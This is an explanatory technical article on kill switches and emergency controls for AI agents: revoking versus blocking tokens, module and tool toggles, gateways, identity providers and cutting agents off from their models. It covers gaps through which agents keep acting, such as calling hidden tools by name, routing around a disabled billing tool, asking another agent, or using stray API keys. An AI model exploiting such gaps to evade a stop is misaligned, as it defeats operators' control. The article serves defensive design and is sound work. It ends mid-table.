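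JFrog lets the operator close the whole service and a platform administrator delete the integration. Deleting the integration revokes every token but leaves the service running. If someone steals a token that lasts a week and the operator closes the service for a day, the token will presumably work again when the service reopens. After a theft, it would be safer to close the service and delete the integration before reopening.

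In Notion, denying a member revokes their current tokens and prevents new connections through the customer's central sign-in. An administrator can safely repeat the command because access stays blocked and Notion removes any tokens that still exist. This helps in an emergency if a script loses its connection halfway and nobody knows which members it has processed. Notion also reports how many tokens it revoked. If the finance director expects the bookkeeper to have one agent and Notion reports two revoked tokens, somebody should look for the other agent.

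Revoking a client does not always block it permanently. In Elastic, nobody can use a revoked client again, so an administrator has to create a new one and distribute its credentials. In Speakeasy, revoking a client's registration ends all its sessions, including those on other MCP servers that share the same source of sessions. But assistants that identify themselves with a web address can register again the next time a user authorises them. To keep such an assistant out, the administrator has to change a separate setting that controls which clients the server accepts.

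### Credentials that revocation misses

A button that revokes OAuth tokens does not stop agents that connect in other ways, and such connections are common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working servers using two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of these, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used long-lived static tokens or API keys. The other 40.55% required no credential to use their tools.

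The figures probably overstate the problem for business software, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer-management system, which exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. An open server like that has no token to revoke, so the only remedy is to close it or restrict who can reach it. Among the servers that required a credential, nearly half used static tokens or keys.

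Superhuman has separate MCP settings for OAuth and for personal access tokens. By default, the tokens keep working without a new sign-in. An administrator who turns off only OAuth therefore stops the assistants that most members use but leaves their scripts connected. The administrator may intend this, but an agent can also use a personal access token.

GitHub lets administrators revoke credentials by type. Its controls used to act on all of a user's credentials together. In August 2026, GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* announced that a customer could, for example, revoke all OAuth tokens but keep the keys that programmers use to upload code. An administrator can do this for one user or for everyone in the enterprise or in one organisation within it. If a leak exposed only AI assistants' OAuth tokens, an administrator could revoke all OAuth tokens while programmers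 kept working.

According to GitHub, the bulk actions do not affect some credentials, including the tokens of applications that a customer has installed for an organisation and that do not act for a particular user. An agent that connects as an installed application would keep its access even after an administrator revoked every user's credentials. The administrator has to suspend or uninstall the application separately.

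The MCP server may also hold credentials for other services, and these can remain valid after the assistant's token is revoked. Suppose the accounting product's server also fetches payments from the wholesaler's bank, using a token from the bank. Revoking the assistant's token stops the assistant from asking for payments, but the bank's token stays in the server's storage. Speakeasy says that revoking a session on its platform does not invalidate the tokens the platform holds for other services. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, 81 connected to another service on the user's behalf. The wholesaler can leave the bank's token in place if a thief has only the assistant's token, but has to revoke access at the bank as well if the thief may have broken into the MCP server itself.

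### Blocking or revoking

Suppose the assistant misread a column of dates and has been sending reminders to customers who have already paid. Nobody has stolen anything. The finance director blocks all agents at the wholesaler, the bookkeeper corrects the assistant's instructions, and the finance director lifts the block an hour later. If 12 people there have connected agents, all 12 agents resume automatically.

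Revocation would make each of the 12 people sign in again. At three minutes each, this would take 36 minutes in total, which is tolerable. Unattended agents may be a bigger problem. If an agent files receipts every night and its owner does not notice that it has lost its connection, receipts could pile up for weeks.

GitHub's warning suggests how large this cost can become. GitHub tells customers to keep bulk revocation for major security incidents, because it is likely to break automated processes and "it could take months of work to restore your original state". A credential that has lost its single sign-on authorisation in this way can't get it back for the same organisations, so users generally have to create new credentials and put them into every process that used the old ones. (Users can reassign one newer type of token instead.)

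When GitHub deletes credentials, the more drastic option, it works through the members in batches and may also delete credentials that people create after the process has begun. A programmer who promptly replaces a token could lose the replacement too. Braze avoids this problem because connections that users make after a revocation starts keep working, but a thief who knows a user's password could also reconnect in the minutes while the revocation runs.

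Mass reconnection creates a security risk because an attacker's message asking staff to reconnect their assistants looks more plausible when 12 people are expecting a real one. The malicious applications in Microsoft's guide rely on this kind of deception. The finance director could lower the risk by telling staff to reconnect from the assistant's own settings and ignore links in emails.

Suppose someone has copied the assistant's refresh token from the bookkeeper's laptop. At 9:05 the finance director blocks all agents, which stops everyone's calls, including the thief's. At 14:00 the laptop is clean, the bookkeeper has a new password, and the finance director lifts the block. Everyone believes the theft is over, but the block alone did not revoke the refresh token. The thief's access token has expired, but the thief can use the refresh token to obtain a new one at 14:01. The new password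 may not prevent this, because renewal does not require a password.

Revoking the bookkeeper's access and refresh tokens would have ended it. The bookkeeper would have had to reconnect one assistant, and the other 11 people would not have noticed anything. The choice is harder when the finance director knows that a thief has a token but not whose it is. Revoking all 12 connections then takes half an hour of work, while leaving one stolen token active could do far more harm. At a company the size of the wholesaler, revoking everything seems clearly right.

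The finance director often won't know at 9:05 whether the cause is a misread column or a thief. In that case, the best first step is to block everything and refuse new authorisations, because both are easy to undo. If new authorisations were still allowed, a thief with the bookkeeper's password could connect a new agent during the block and wait for it to end. The finance director can then review the connections and logs, revoke anything that looks suspicious or unexplained, and lift the block for the rest.

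This procedure requires a product that separates the two actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for such a separation and gives an agent's identity four possible states: "registered", "active", "suspended" and "retired". A suspended agent can return, and a retired one remains on record so that investigators can see what it did. Elastic similarly keeps revoked connections visible for 90 days unless someone deletes them earlier. Braze's MCP switch does not allow the gentler first step, because turning it off revokes every token at once. An administrator who acts on a false alarm therefore forces every user to reconnect.

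The same reasoning applies to the vendor. If 300 tenants have agents and each has 12 users, revoking every connection means 3,600 new sign-ins, which would take users about 180 hours in total at three minutes each. A platform-wide block is enough if a fault in the agent interface shows one tenant's invoices to another, because no credential has leaked and the old connections are safe to restore once the vendor has fixed the fault. If the fault wrote tokens into a log file that outsiders could read, the vendor has to revoke those tokens before it lifts the block.

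## Switching off single modules and tools

Switching off the whole agent interface is excessive when the problem is limited to one part of the product. If the wholesaler's assistant puts wrong prices on invoices, the finance director may want to close billing to agents but let them keep filing receipts in document storage. A toggle for one module can do this, but the vendor first has to decide what "billing off" means.

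### Four meanings of "off"

A developer can connect a billing toggle to the menu that people click, the server code that handles billing requests, billing's background jobs, or the list of tools that agents receive. Suppose billing sends recurring invoices every night. The table shows what happens if the toggle controls only one of these four parts.

| What the toggle does | Bookkeeper in a browser | Assistant | Nightly invoices |
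| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hides the billing menu | Can still open billing from a bookmark | Works | Go out |
| Refuses billing requests | Gets an error | Gets an error | Probably go out, because the job starts inside the product |
| Stops billing's background jobs | Works | Works | Stop |
| Removes billing tools from agents' lists | Works | Can still call a tool it already knows | Go out |

If billing calculates the wrong prices, the finance director needs to hide the billing menu, stop the nightly job, block billing requests at the server, and remove the agents' billing tools. If only the assistant is at fault, the server should refuse agents' billing requests and remove their tools, but leave the menu and the nightly job alone. That takes two toggles, one for billing and one for agents' access to billing. With only a single "Billing" toggle, the finance director can't stop the assistant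 without also stopping the bookkeeper's work.

Turning off the AI_ENABLED variable in Directus removes the built-in assistant's routes and sidebar and replaces its settings with a notice. The notice keeps administrators from looking for a fault when the operator has turned the assistant off on purpose. Outside agents have a separate variable, MCP_ENABLED, so an operator can block agents that users bring themselves while keeping the built-in assistant, whose AI supplier the company may have vetted.

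### Why hiding a tool is not enough

Hiding a feature is often enough to keep people from using it. As Hodgson explains in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017), developers can hide an unfinished feature's button even though the feature itself may be publicly reachable at an address that users are unlikely to discover. An agent doesn't need the button because it calls a tool by name, which it may have from an earlier list, the vendor's public documentation or a previous conversation.

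One MCP server, which lets agents manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, had three settings for restricting what agents could do, such as allowing only tools that read data. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, versions before 3.6.0 applied these settings to the list of tools but not to the calls, so any client could still call a restricted tool by name. The entry describes the control as "effectively cosmetic" and rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. An administrator who checked the settings against an assistant's tool list would have found nothing wrong, so a proper test has to call a tool that is supposed to be off.

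GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a related fault in the agent program OpenClaw. The program filtered its core tools by the operator's policy, then added tools from other bundled sources, so a tool that the policy would have denied could stay available. A check at each call would catch both mistakes because it applies no matter how the tool got onto the list.

### The rule for a single call

A server should allow an agent's call only if all of these conditions hold:

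1. The operator allows agent access on the platform (P).
2. The tenant allows agent access (T).
3. Every module that the tool touches is on for agents (M₁ to Mₙ, for n modules).
4. The tool itself is on (K).
5. The user has permission to do what the tool does (U).
6. The token's scope covers it (S).

In logical notation, with ∧ for "and":

allowed = P ∧ T ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ ∧ K ∧ U ∧ S

Any one setting can block a call, and no other setting can override the block. If the billing module is off, turning on the "create invoice" tool has no effect.

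Suppose "create invoice" reads a customer's record, writes an invoice and saves a PDF of it in document storage. Customer records belong to the core of the product, which all modules share and which has no toggle of its own. The finance director has switched billing off for agents. The platform, the tenant, document storage and the tool are all on, the bookkeeper may create invoices, and the token's scope includes them. The server still has to refuse the call because one of the two modules it touches is off. The other tools fare as follows:

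| Tool | Modules it touches | Result while billing is off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up customer | None | Allowed |
| Create invoice | Billing, document storage | Refused |
| Send reminder | Billing | Refused |
| Record payment | Payments, billing | Refused, because it marks an invoice as paid |
| File receipt | Document storage | Allowed |

The server should check all the conditions before it runs any part of the tool. Otherwise, "create invoice" might save a PDF of an invoice and then fail to save the invoice itself.

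Condition 3 is the hardest to get right, because someone has to declare which modules each tool touches. A developer could easily list "record payment" under payments and forget that it also changes an invoice, which would let agents keep changing invoices while billing is off. To catch such mistakes, billing's own code can check the toggle again whenever an agent's call tries to change an invoice. The early check is still needed, because the second check may stop a tool after it has saved the payment but before it marks the invoice as paid, unless both changes are in one database transaction.

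The rule can also block tools unnecessarily. If document storage is off, "create invoice" fails just because it can't save a PDF. The vendor could make the PDF optional, as long as the tool reports skipping it, or split the tool in two.

The order of the checks affects only which error the server returns. The server should check the toggles before the scope, so that Claude doesn't ask the bookkeeper to approve access to a module that is switched off.

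A module may also be off because the customer hasn't paid for it. García-Fernández, Parejo and Ruiz-Cortés (2025), in *HORIZON*, found that Salesforce's published pricing allowed up to 10 configurations in November 2019 and more than 12,000 in July 2024. Vendors use toggles to give each customer the features in its subscription. The emergency switch should be a separate setting, and a module should count as on only if both settings allow it. If one toggle served both purposes and the wholesaler upgraded its subscription during an emergency, the sales system would set billing to "on" and undo the stop.

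### Box's controls for groups of tools

Box, which sells online file storage to businesses, lets a customer's administrator control agents' tools by category, such as "Files and Folders" or "Search". Box offers four settings for each category:

- "Disable all tools" leaves agents with no tools in the category.
- "Enable read-only tools" leaves only the tools that read data.
- "Enable read & write tools" also allows those that create or change data.
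- "Custom configuration" lets the administrator choose tools one by one.

Box hides disabled tools and refuses calls to them. If an agent found a tool before the administrator disabled it and then tries to call it, the server returns an error such as "Tool has been disabled by the enterprise admin", although some clients show only a general message like "tool not found". The more specific message is useful when other tools still work, because the agent can report the problem and continue with its other tasks. The agent may also look for a workaround. With billing off, for example, it could write an invoice as an ordinary document and save it in document storage, which a billing toggle can't prevent.

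Box says it offers these controls because of the risk from agents that can access sensitive data, change things and communicate with the outside. It adds that an operation that changes data can also be used to leak it. The read-only setting prevents that kind of leak inside Box. But an agent that can still read a confidential file may be able to send it out with another company's email tool, which Box's settings don't govern.

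A read-only setting also requires each tool to either read or write, not both. The gateway company Zuplo points out that Stripe, a payments company, has separate tools for reading and writing, and that when a product combines them in one tool, the administrator can only allow both or neither. The accounting product's "create invoice" would count as a writing tool, so the vendor needs a separate "look up invoice" tool for agents with read-only access.

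Box's settings apply to the customer's whole enterprise. Administrators cannot set them for one user, group or assistant, so disabling a tool because one team's assistant misfiled documents disables it for everyone.

Choosing a setting for a category also resets the toggles of all its tools. An administrator who picked six tools by hand and then chose "Disable all tools" in an emergency would presumably lose that selection. The administrator should be able to reconstruct it from Box's logs, which record who made each change, when, and the old and new values. A separate emergency setting that preserved the selection would be safer.

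### Superhuman's controls for content

Superhuman lets administrators block agents from particular workspaces and folders, whichever tool the agents use. The block covers reading and writing, and it includes subfolders. Existing connections keep working for everything else. In the accounting product, a similar control could keep agents out of a folder of salary letters while leaving the rest of document storage open.

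The restriction applies to all members, whether they connect through OAuth or personal access tokens. In Superhuman's example, if an administrator blocks a workspace called "C-Staff", no agent can read it through MCP, even for a member with explicit permission to use MCP.

Content restrictions depend on where people keep their documents. If someone moves a salary letter from a blocked folder to an open one, agents can presumably read it. An administrator also selects the workspaces to block, so a new workspace is presumably open to agents until the administrator blocks it.

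Superhuman's own AI features have a separate setting, which administrators also control by workspace. An administrator has to use both settings to keep all AI out of "C-Staff".

### Sign-in and consent for one module

Some modules have their own sign-in page. Suppose the wholesaler's customers log in to a portal in the billing module to see and pay their invoices. If the finance director has closed billing only to agents, the portal should stay open to these customers. But if a fault in billing shows customers one another's invoices, the portal has to close too, because it displays the same data.

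As with agents, closing the sign-in page does not stop customers who are already logged in, so the server also has to refuse the portal's requests. The page should probably stay at its address and show a notice that explains the interruption and gives another way to pay. A customer who clicks "pay" in a reminder and gets a "not found" error may suspect fraud.

If several modules share the page, however, the product should let everyone log in and block only the billing features. If the wholesaler's employees use the page to reach their payslips, for example, closing it when billing is switched off would shut them out too.

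Agents sign in through a consent screen, which should leave out billing while billing is off. Otherwise, a user could approve access that has no effect until billing is turned on weeks later, when the user may have forgotten about it.

Directus's variable for agents' sign-in, MCP_OAUTH_ENABLED, controls the endpoints for authorisation, tokens, registration and revocation together. An operator who sets it to false to prevent new connections therefore also removes the endpoint where an assistant can revoke its tokens. Other vendors would do better to keep revocation available whenever sign-in is disabled.

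Consent that users gave earlier is harder to handle, because one token may cover several modules. If the bookkeeper approved access to invoices and documents together, revoking the token to stop billing access may also cut off document storage. For a short stop, it is simplest to leave the consent and token in place and use the toggle to block billing calls. The bookkeeper's list of connected assistants should show billing as "approved, currently off", so they can still withdraw consent in the meantime.

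Asking the user for consent again would be more reasonable if billing has been off for months or comes back with new tools. Someone who agreed to an assistant that sends reminders may not expect it to issue refunds. The authorization server can prompt a new request by leaving the billing scope out of the assistant's next token. Once billing is on again, the assistant's first billing call fails because the token lacks that scope, and a client such as Claude then asks the user for consent.

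### Types of toggle and their upkeep

Developers used toggles long before AI agents, and what they learned about the drawbacks applies here too. Hodgson distinguishes four types. Release toggles hide unfinished work, usually for a week or two. Experiment toggles show different versions to different users for hours or weeks. Ops toggles let operators disable a feature that causes trouble. Permissioning toggles give some users features that others lack, sometimes for years. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) adds a fifth type, development toggles, for testing and debugging.

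A module toggle that reflects a tenant's everyday choice is a permissioning toggle, and an emergency switch for the same module is an ops toggle. Developers must build an ops toggle so that operators can change it very quickly. Changing a release toggle may require a new software release, which is acceptable for a planned launch. But a vendor that reuses the release toggle from billing's launch as a kill switch may find during an emergency that it can't turn billing off without a new release.

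Toggles can also depend on each other. For example, a payments module has little use while billing is off, because it needs invoices to pay. García-Fernández and colleagues recommend linking such features, so that the software evaluates the dependent one only if the main one is on. The links are not always obvious. *On the Interaction of Feature Toggles* examined five open-source projects and found that 7% of toggles interacted with other toggles and 33% with other expressions in the code. These interactions grew by 22% on average over time.

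In a large product, there may be no one who knows all the dependencies between modules. Microsoft Office has about 12,000 active feature flags, or toggles, and flags that depend on each other can be far apart in the code. *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office* (Schröder, Kevic and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that looks for these dependencies in logs of when the software checked each flag. Over 90% of the dependencies it reported were real. A vendor could use the same approach to find out what else stops working when billing is off, but only for code that runs while the software is recording the logs.

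### Testing 4,096 combinations

Suppose the accounting product has separate toggles for people, agents and background jobs in each of its four modules, making 12 in all. If each can be switched independently, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and every further toggle doubles the number. Testing them all at one minute per run would take about 68 hours.

Testers need far fewer runs if they cover every on/off state of each small group of toggles instead of every combination of all the toggles. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) lists the smallest number of runs needed. For 12 toggles, 7 runs cover all four on/off states of every pair, 15 runs cover every group of three, and 24 runs cover every group of four.

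Testing combinations of a few toggles works because most faults depend on only a few settings. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that it has never seen a failure involving more than six. Covering every on/off combination of any six out of 12 toggles takes at most 128 runs, or about two hours at a minute each.

These short test plans assume that any combination of settings is possible. If payments can't be on while billing is off, the testers have to replace the runs that include this state, and may need a few more. The runs also have to check more than the tool list, because a test that looked only at the list would have passed the faulty Kubernetes server in every configuration.

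Hodgson suggests testing the configuration that will be live, both with the new toggles on and with them off. Software with 500 tenants may have hundreds of live configurations, so it would be sensible to add 12 runs, each with one toggle off and everything else on. An emergency is likely to produce that state, and shorter test plans may not include it.

### Toggles that outlive their purpose

Old toggles accumulate because developers add them faster than they remove them. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced the toggles in Kubernetes and in GitLab, a platform for software development:

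| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Toggles added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Toggles removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active toggles older than any removed one | 8 | 25 |

Toggles in both projects last for about six releases, so the gap in lifespan mostly reflects how often each project publishes a new version. Tërnava treats the oldest toggles as permanent in practice, although developers had meant them to be temporary.

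A forgotten toggle can be dangerous if someone turns it on again. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) mentions a trading firm that reused an old flag and set off $460 million of unintended trades within 45 minutes. Hodgson identifies the firm as Knight Capital and notes that other things also went wrong.

Chandratre and Datar work at the delivery company DoorDash, which has more than 56,000 flags and adds about 2,300 a month. In May 2026, 1,659 were stale. Removing one by hand takes an estimated one to two hours, so the company built a system of AI agents to do it. Engineers accepted the system's changes for 45 of 50 flags, 14 of them after minor revisions, at an average cost of $4.79 per flag. In the other five cases, the agents missed some of the code that should have been removed.

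Automatic cleanup could remove a kill switch by mistake. DoorDash counts a flag as stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, nobody has archived or retired it, and it is not on a list of exceptions. An emergency switch unused for a year meets the first three conditions. Unless it is on the list of exceptions, the cleanup replaces it with its current value, which would leave access on permanently. An engineer at DoorDash confirms the value first, but could well approve "on" because that is the correct current value. Kill switches therefore belong on the list of exceptions.

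Expiry dates, which some teams use to force a cleanup, don't suit a switch that has to last. A clear description is more useful. An administrator under pressure can't easily tell what a toggle named "bill_agt_2" does, but can understand "Stops agents from reading or changing invoices; staff are not affected."

### When an agent's tool list is out of date

Toggles for single tools change the tool list more often than a switch for the whole interface does, so agents are more likely to hold an old copy of the list. Box warns that an assistant may try to call a tool that is now off, or fail to see one that an administrator has just turned on. Box advises closing and reopening the client, which is easy with the bookkeeper's assistant but harder with one that runs unattended at night.

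Model Context Protocol allows a client to fetch the tool list again before its copy expires if a call fails unexpectedly, for example because the server no longer recognises the tool. But a tool that has just been switched back on produces no such error, because it is missing from the assistant's copy and the assistant doesn't call it. An assistant may therefore detect within seconds that billing is off, but not detect that it is back on until the copy expires.

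A server can send a long tool list in several pages. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) explains that each page has its own expiry time and that nothing keeps the pages consistent with one another. If billing's tools are spread over two pages, an assistant may lose "look up invoice" but keep "create invoice" for a few minutes, and might then try to create an invoice without checking whether one already exists. A server that applies the billing toggle to every call would refuse, but the assistant would have wasted effort on a plan that could not work. Placing all of a module's tools on the same page would make this mismatch less likely.

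## Switches outside the product: gateways and identity providers

Port's customers cannot switch off its MCP server for their own organisation. Even when products do have switches, a customer may need to use several to stop one agent. If the wholesaler's assistant also uses an email service and a shared calendar, the finance director has to find the right settings page in three products.

A company can control agents from outside the products they use. A gateway can block an agent's tool calls before they reach any product, and an identity provider can stop issuing the agent's credentials. Some companies also route the traffic between an agent and its language model through a gateway. If they block that traffic, the agent can't generate its next action.

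### Refusing tool calls at a gateway

MintMCP's gateway gives agents one or more addresses, called Virtual MCPs, each with its own tools and access rules. The gateway passes permitted calls to the accounting product or other software the customer has connected.

MintMCP has one kill switch for the whole organisation. When an administrator uses it, the gateway rejects every tool call, and agents that were already connected fail at their next request. This applies to agents that act under a user's identity and to those that sign in with their own. Agents that use ordinary web requests instead of MCP get a 403 error. MCP clients get a protocol error with the message "Gateway calls are currently disabled for this organization". They may pass this message to the language model, so the assistant can explain to the user why its tools have stopped working.

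People can still use the accounting product, since their browsers don't go through the gateway. Administrators keep their access to MintMCP's settings and logs, and the switch does not affect other MintMCP customers.

MintMCP's kill switch doesn't cover Admin MCP, which lets an administrator's own agent manage the gateway, for instance by restarting a connection to a product. This is convenient during an investigation, but if the agent that went wrong belongs to an administrator, it may still be able to change the gateway's configuration. Suspending that administrator in the company's identity provider as well would be safer, because MintMCP then deactivates the user and ends their active sessions.

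When the administrator turns traffic back on, most clients reconnect without any action by users. If credentials were stolen, someone has to replace them first.

A gateway can also make up for toggles that a product lacks. If the accounting product has no separate toggle for billing, the wholesaler can disable "create invoice" and "send reminder" at the gateway. MintMCP removes a disabled tool from the tool list and rejects calls to it. An administrator can also freeze the list, so that a tool the vendor adds during the emergency stays off until someone approves it. But someone at the wholesaler has to work out which tools affect billing, including less obvious ones such as "record payment".

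Stopping every agent in the organisation is too much if only one is at fault. Redpanda, a data infrastructure company, offers a switch that stops a single agent. It is part of the Agentic Data Plane, a set of gateways between a customer's agents and everything they use. The switch cuts the agent off from its language models, its MCP servers and other agents until someone releases it. An administrator can operate the switch by hand or set a policy that triggers it. Cutting the link to other agents matters because an agent that can no longer call "send reminder" could otherwise ask a second agent to do it.

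The switch is new, so customers can't have had much experience with it yet. Redpanda's *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore* (2026) still listed it as "coming soon" on August 3, and Redpanda's *Control & Govern* (2026) included it by late October.

How much the switch stops depends on who runs the agent. Redpanda runs managed agents itself, while customers run self-managed agents on their own machines and send the agents' traffic through Redpanda's gateways. When an administrator cuts off a self-managed agent, the gateways refuse its requests, but the program keeps running. It can still read files on its computer, and if it finds a key there for the accounting product's ordinary API, it can call that API directly.

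Redpanda argues that outside control is only as strong as the least-covered part of an agent's path. It lists those parts as the calls to the model and tools, the data, the computer the agent runs on and the record of what the agent did, and says its product is present in all of them. This claim seems too strong for self-managed agents, because the customer runs the computer.

### Stopping new credentials at the identity provider

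An identity provider receives an agent's requests for credentials but normally doesn't receive its tool calls. If the provider refuses the next request, the agent can keep using the token it already has.

Okta, whose service signs in employees at many companies, announced in March that it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent strays from its task, and called this a "kill switch" (Okta, 2026). Its support page describes a weaker, manual procedure. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but existing ones "remain valid until expiry unless administrators explicitly revoke them".

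The two descriptions may concern different features. The announcement attributes the instant revocation to Universal Logout, while the support page explains how to disable an agent. The announcement also warned that features not yet on sale might arrive late or never. An administrator writing an emergency plan should rely on the support page and add revoking existing tokens as a fourth step. That step may not work immediately if the accounting product accepts self-contained tokens without checking for revocation.

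Disabling the authorization server may also cause damage elsewhere, since any other application that gets its tokens there would presumably lose access too.

Okta's Agent Gateway gives agents access to tools from several MCP servers and records what the agents do. If an assistant's calls go through the gateway, Okta can refuse each one. When an administrator deactivates the assistant, Okta therefore blocks its requests even if they use unexpired tokens. Without the gateway, Okta doesn't handle the assistant's calls, so it can't block them.

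After an administrator reactivates the agent, it has to authenticate again to get a new token, but its credentials stay the same. Anyone who has copied the agent's private key could therefore get a new token as soon as the agent is active again, so the administrator should replace the key before reactivating the agent. Okta lets an administrator deactivate a key only if the agent has at least two, so the administrator has to add the new key before deactivating the old one.

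An Okta administrator can also deactivate only the connection between an agent and one resource. This would block the assistant from the accounting product but preserve its access to email and calendar. That is probably enough for an assistant that puts wrong prices on invoices.

### Microsoft Entra: one agent, one blueprint or all agents

Microsoft's Entra ID can stop agents at several levels, from a single agent to every agent in a directory. Entra calls a directory a "tenant", and it usually belongs to one company.

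Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that many agents in Entra come from a shared template called a blueprint. A company publishes a blueprint in its own directory, and other companies can use it to create up to 250 agents in each of theirs. Each of these directories also gets a "blueprint principal", which represents the blueprint there.

The agents have no passwords or keys of their own. To sign one in, the service behind it presents the blueprint's credential and receives an intermediate token that names the agent. It then exchanges this for a token with which the agent can work. An administrator can interrupt the process in different places:

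| Action | Agents that can no longer get tokens | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disable an agent identity | That agent | One directory |
| Disable a blueprint principal | All agents from that blueprint | One directory |
| Disable a blueprint in all tenants | All agents from that blueprint | Every directory that uses it |
| Apply three blocking policies | All agents with an Entra agent identity | One directory |

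Suppose the accounting vendor publishes a blueprint for a debt-collection agent, and 300 of its customers create agents from it. At 250 agents each, up to 75,000 agents could depend on the blueprint. If the wholesaler's agent misbehaves and the vendor disables the blueprint everywhere, the other 299 companies lose their agents too, even though they changed no settings.

Microsoft's documentation only recently began to warn that disabling a blueprint globally can make agents in other tenants fail or lose functions, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the documentation. A later entry records that the command is now called "Disable in all tenants". The new name is clearer, since an administrator in a hurry could easily have read "Disable" alone as applying only to their own company.

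Sometimes the vendor does need to stop every agent from a blueprint, for example when a thief has the blueprint's credential and can sign in as any of those agents in any of the 300 directories. A customer that doesn't want to wait for the vendor can disable its own blueprint principal. Rencore, which sells tools for managing Microsoft's services, offers this as an automated action and calls it a kill switch for every agent from the blueprint in that tenant.

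The finance director may not know that the wholesaler depends on another company's blueprint. When an employee first signs in to an outside company's agent, Microsoft shows a consent page, and accepting it can add the blueprint principal to the employee's directory. According to Microsoft, an administrator can see the agents linked to a blueprint on its page before disabling it. A vendor shouldn't assume that this list includes the agents in its customers' directories.

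Disabling a blueprint is also much safer than deleting it. Microsoft leaves everything in place when an administrator disables a blueprint, but deleting one also removes all the agents created from it, and nobody can restore them after 30 days.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* recommends three policies to stop all agents in a company. They are set in Conditional Access, the part of Entra that decides who may receive a token. The first policy blocks agents that act under their own identity. The second blocks agents that have a user account, perhaps with a mailbox. The third stops people from signing in to agents and agents from acting on people's behalf.

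The policy for agents' own identities doesn't cover an agent that acts on behalf of a person, like the bookkeeper's assistant. The agent's token represents the person, so Entra applies the policies for that person. The finance director would need the policy on users' access to agents, and should apply all three policies if it isn't clear how each agent signs in.

Microsoft advises administrators to run the policies in "report-only" mode first, which shows what they would block without blocking it. There is no time for this trial during an emergency, such as when an agent is deleting invoices. It would be sensible to create the policies in advance, study the reports and leave the policies in report-only mode, so that the administrator only has to turn on enforcement in an emergency.

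Even together, the three policies leave gaps. They only block new tokens, so an agent can presumably keep using one it already has. They also don't cover agents without an Entra agent identity. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft products for building agents, could register agents as ordinary applications. Microsoft began migrating the Copilot Studio agents automatically in September 2026. An administrator has to find any agents still registered this way among the company's other applications and disable them.

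Microsoft also warns that some of its own products rely on agents having identities and may fail without them, sometimes "quietly", which means more calls to the helpdesk. It also warns that if a company leaves the block in place for long, its developers may register new agents as ordinary applications to get around it. The administrator would then find it harder to tell agents from other software and would have less control than before.

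### Cutting the agent off from its model

An agent sends its language model a description of the task and the results so far, and the model returns the next step. Cutting off the model has an advantage over refusing the agent's tool calls, because an agent that still has its model may respond to a refusal by trying another tool or looking for a way around it, and the company pays for the model while it does.

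CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, launched a switch of this kind on November 3, 2026, as part of Falcon Guardian, its software for controlling agents. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch can block an agent's access to its models through CrowdStrike's gateway or another company's. The models keep running for everyone else.

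CrowdStrike (2026) advertises the switch as a way to "terminate rogue agents at the root", but at launch the controls for stopping agents on employees' computers, in cloud systems, through identities, in online business software and in browsers were still in development. CrowdStrike planned to add the termination of agents on computers soon but gave no date. The summary of its blog post more modestly describes a control over model access that will "lay the foundation" for wider containment.

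Falcon Guardian had some control over employees' computers before this. When it launched in September, it could find agents running inside a company and shut down those that the security team had not approved, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). Stopping an approved agent that has started to misbehave is a different task, which may be why that ability came later. EconoTimes' *Falcon Guardian Adds Runtime Controls to CrowdStrike’s AI Security Tools* (2026) puts the gateway at the pre-beta stage on September 1, nine weeks before the kill switch arrived.

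A model switch may not stop all of the wholesaler's forty reminders. If the assistant asks its model before each reminder, it stops after the one it is working on. But an assistant that can write and run code may have written a short script to send all forty, and the script will finish the list because it doesn't need the model. The assistant's access token for the accounting product also stays valid, so a thief who has copied it can use it with any other program.

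A gateway switch has no effect on model traffic that bypasses the gateway. An agent may have a backup model, possibly one running on the same computer. If a supplier hosts the assistant, traffic between the assistant and its model may stay entirely on the supplier's machines, where the customer can't put a gateway. The customer then has to suspend the assistant in the supplier's settings or refuse its calls somewhere else.

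MuleSoft, which makes software that connects business systems, lets customers place a "model proxy" between their agents and a model. Its *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a kill switch that works only at the proxies where an administrator has applied it in advance. If a company has six proxies and applies the switch to only five, an agent can still reach a model through the sixth.

The proxy also has to recognise the agent. MuleSoft reads the agent's identity from a signed token and looks for an exact match in a list of blocked agents. If an administrator enters "Reminder-agent" by hand and the token contains "reminder-agent", the agent keeps its access. Administrators normally select an agent that MuleSoft's detection system has flagged, review what it did and then quarantine it, so they don't have to type its name. Even then, the detection system and the proxy have to read the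 identity from the same field of the token, or the proxy may not block the flagged agent.

MuleSoft's quarantine can be reversed within seconds and leaves other agents running. MuleSoft points out that on many platforms the only way to stop an agent is to shut down the environment it runs in, which also stops every healthy agent there.

### What each switch misses

The table shows what happens to different agents at the wholesaler if the finance director uses only one of the three switches. The first row describes the arrangement these products are designed for.

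| How the agent works | Tool gateway closed | Identity provider stops issuing tokens | Model gateway closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
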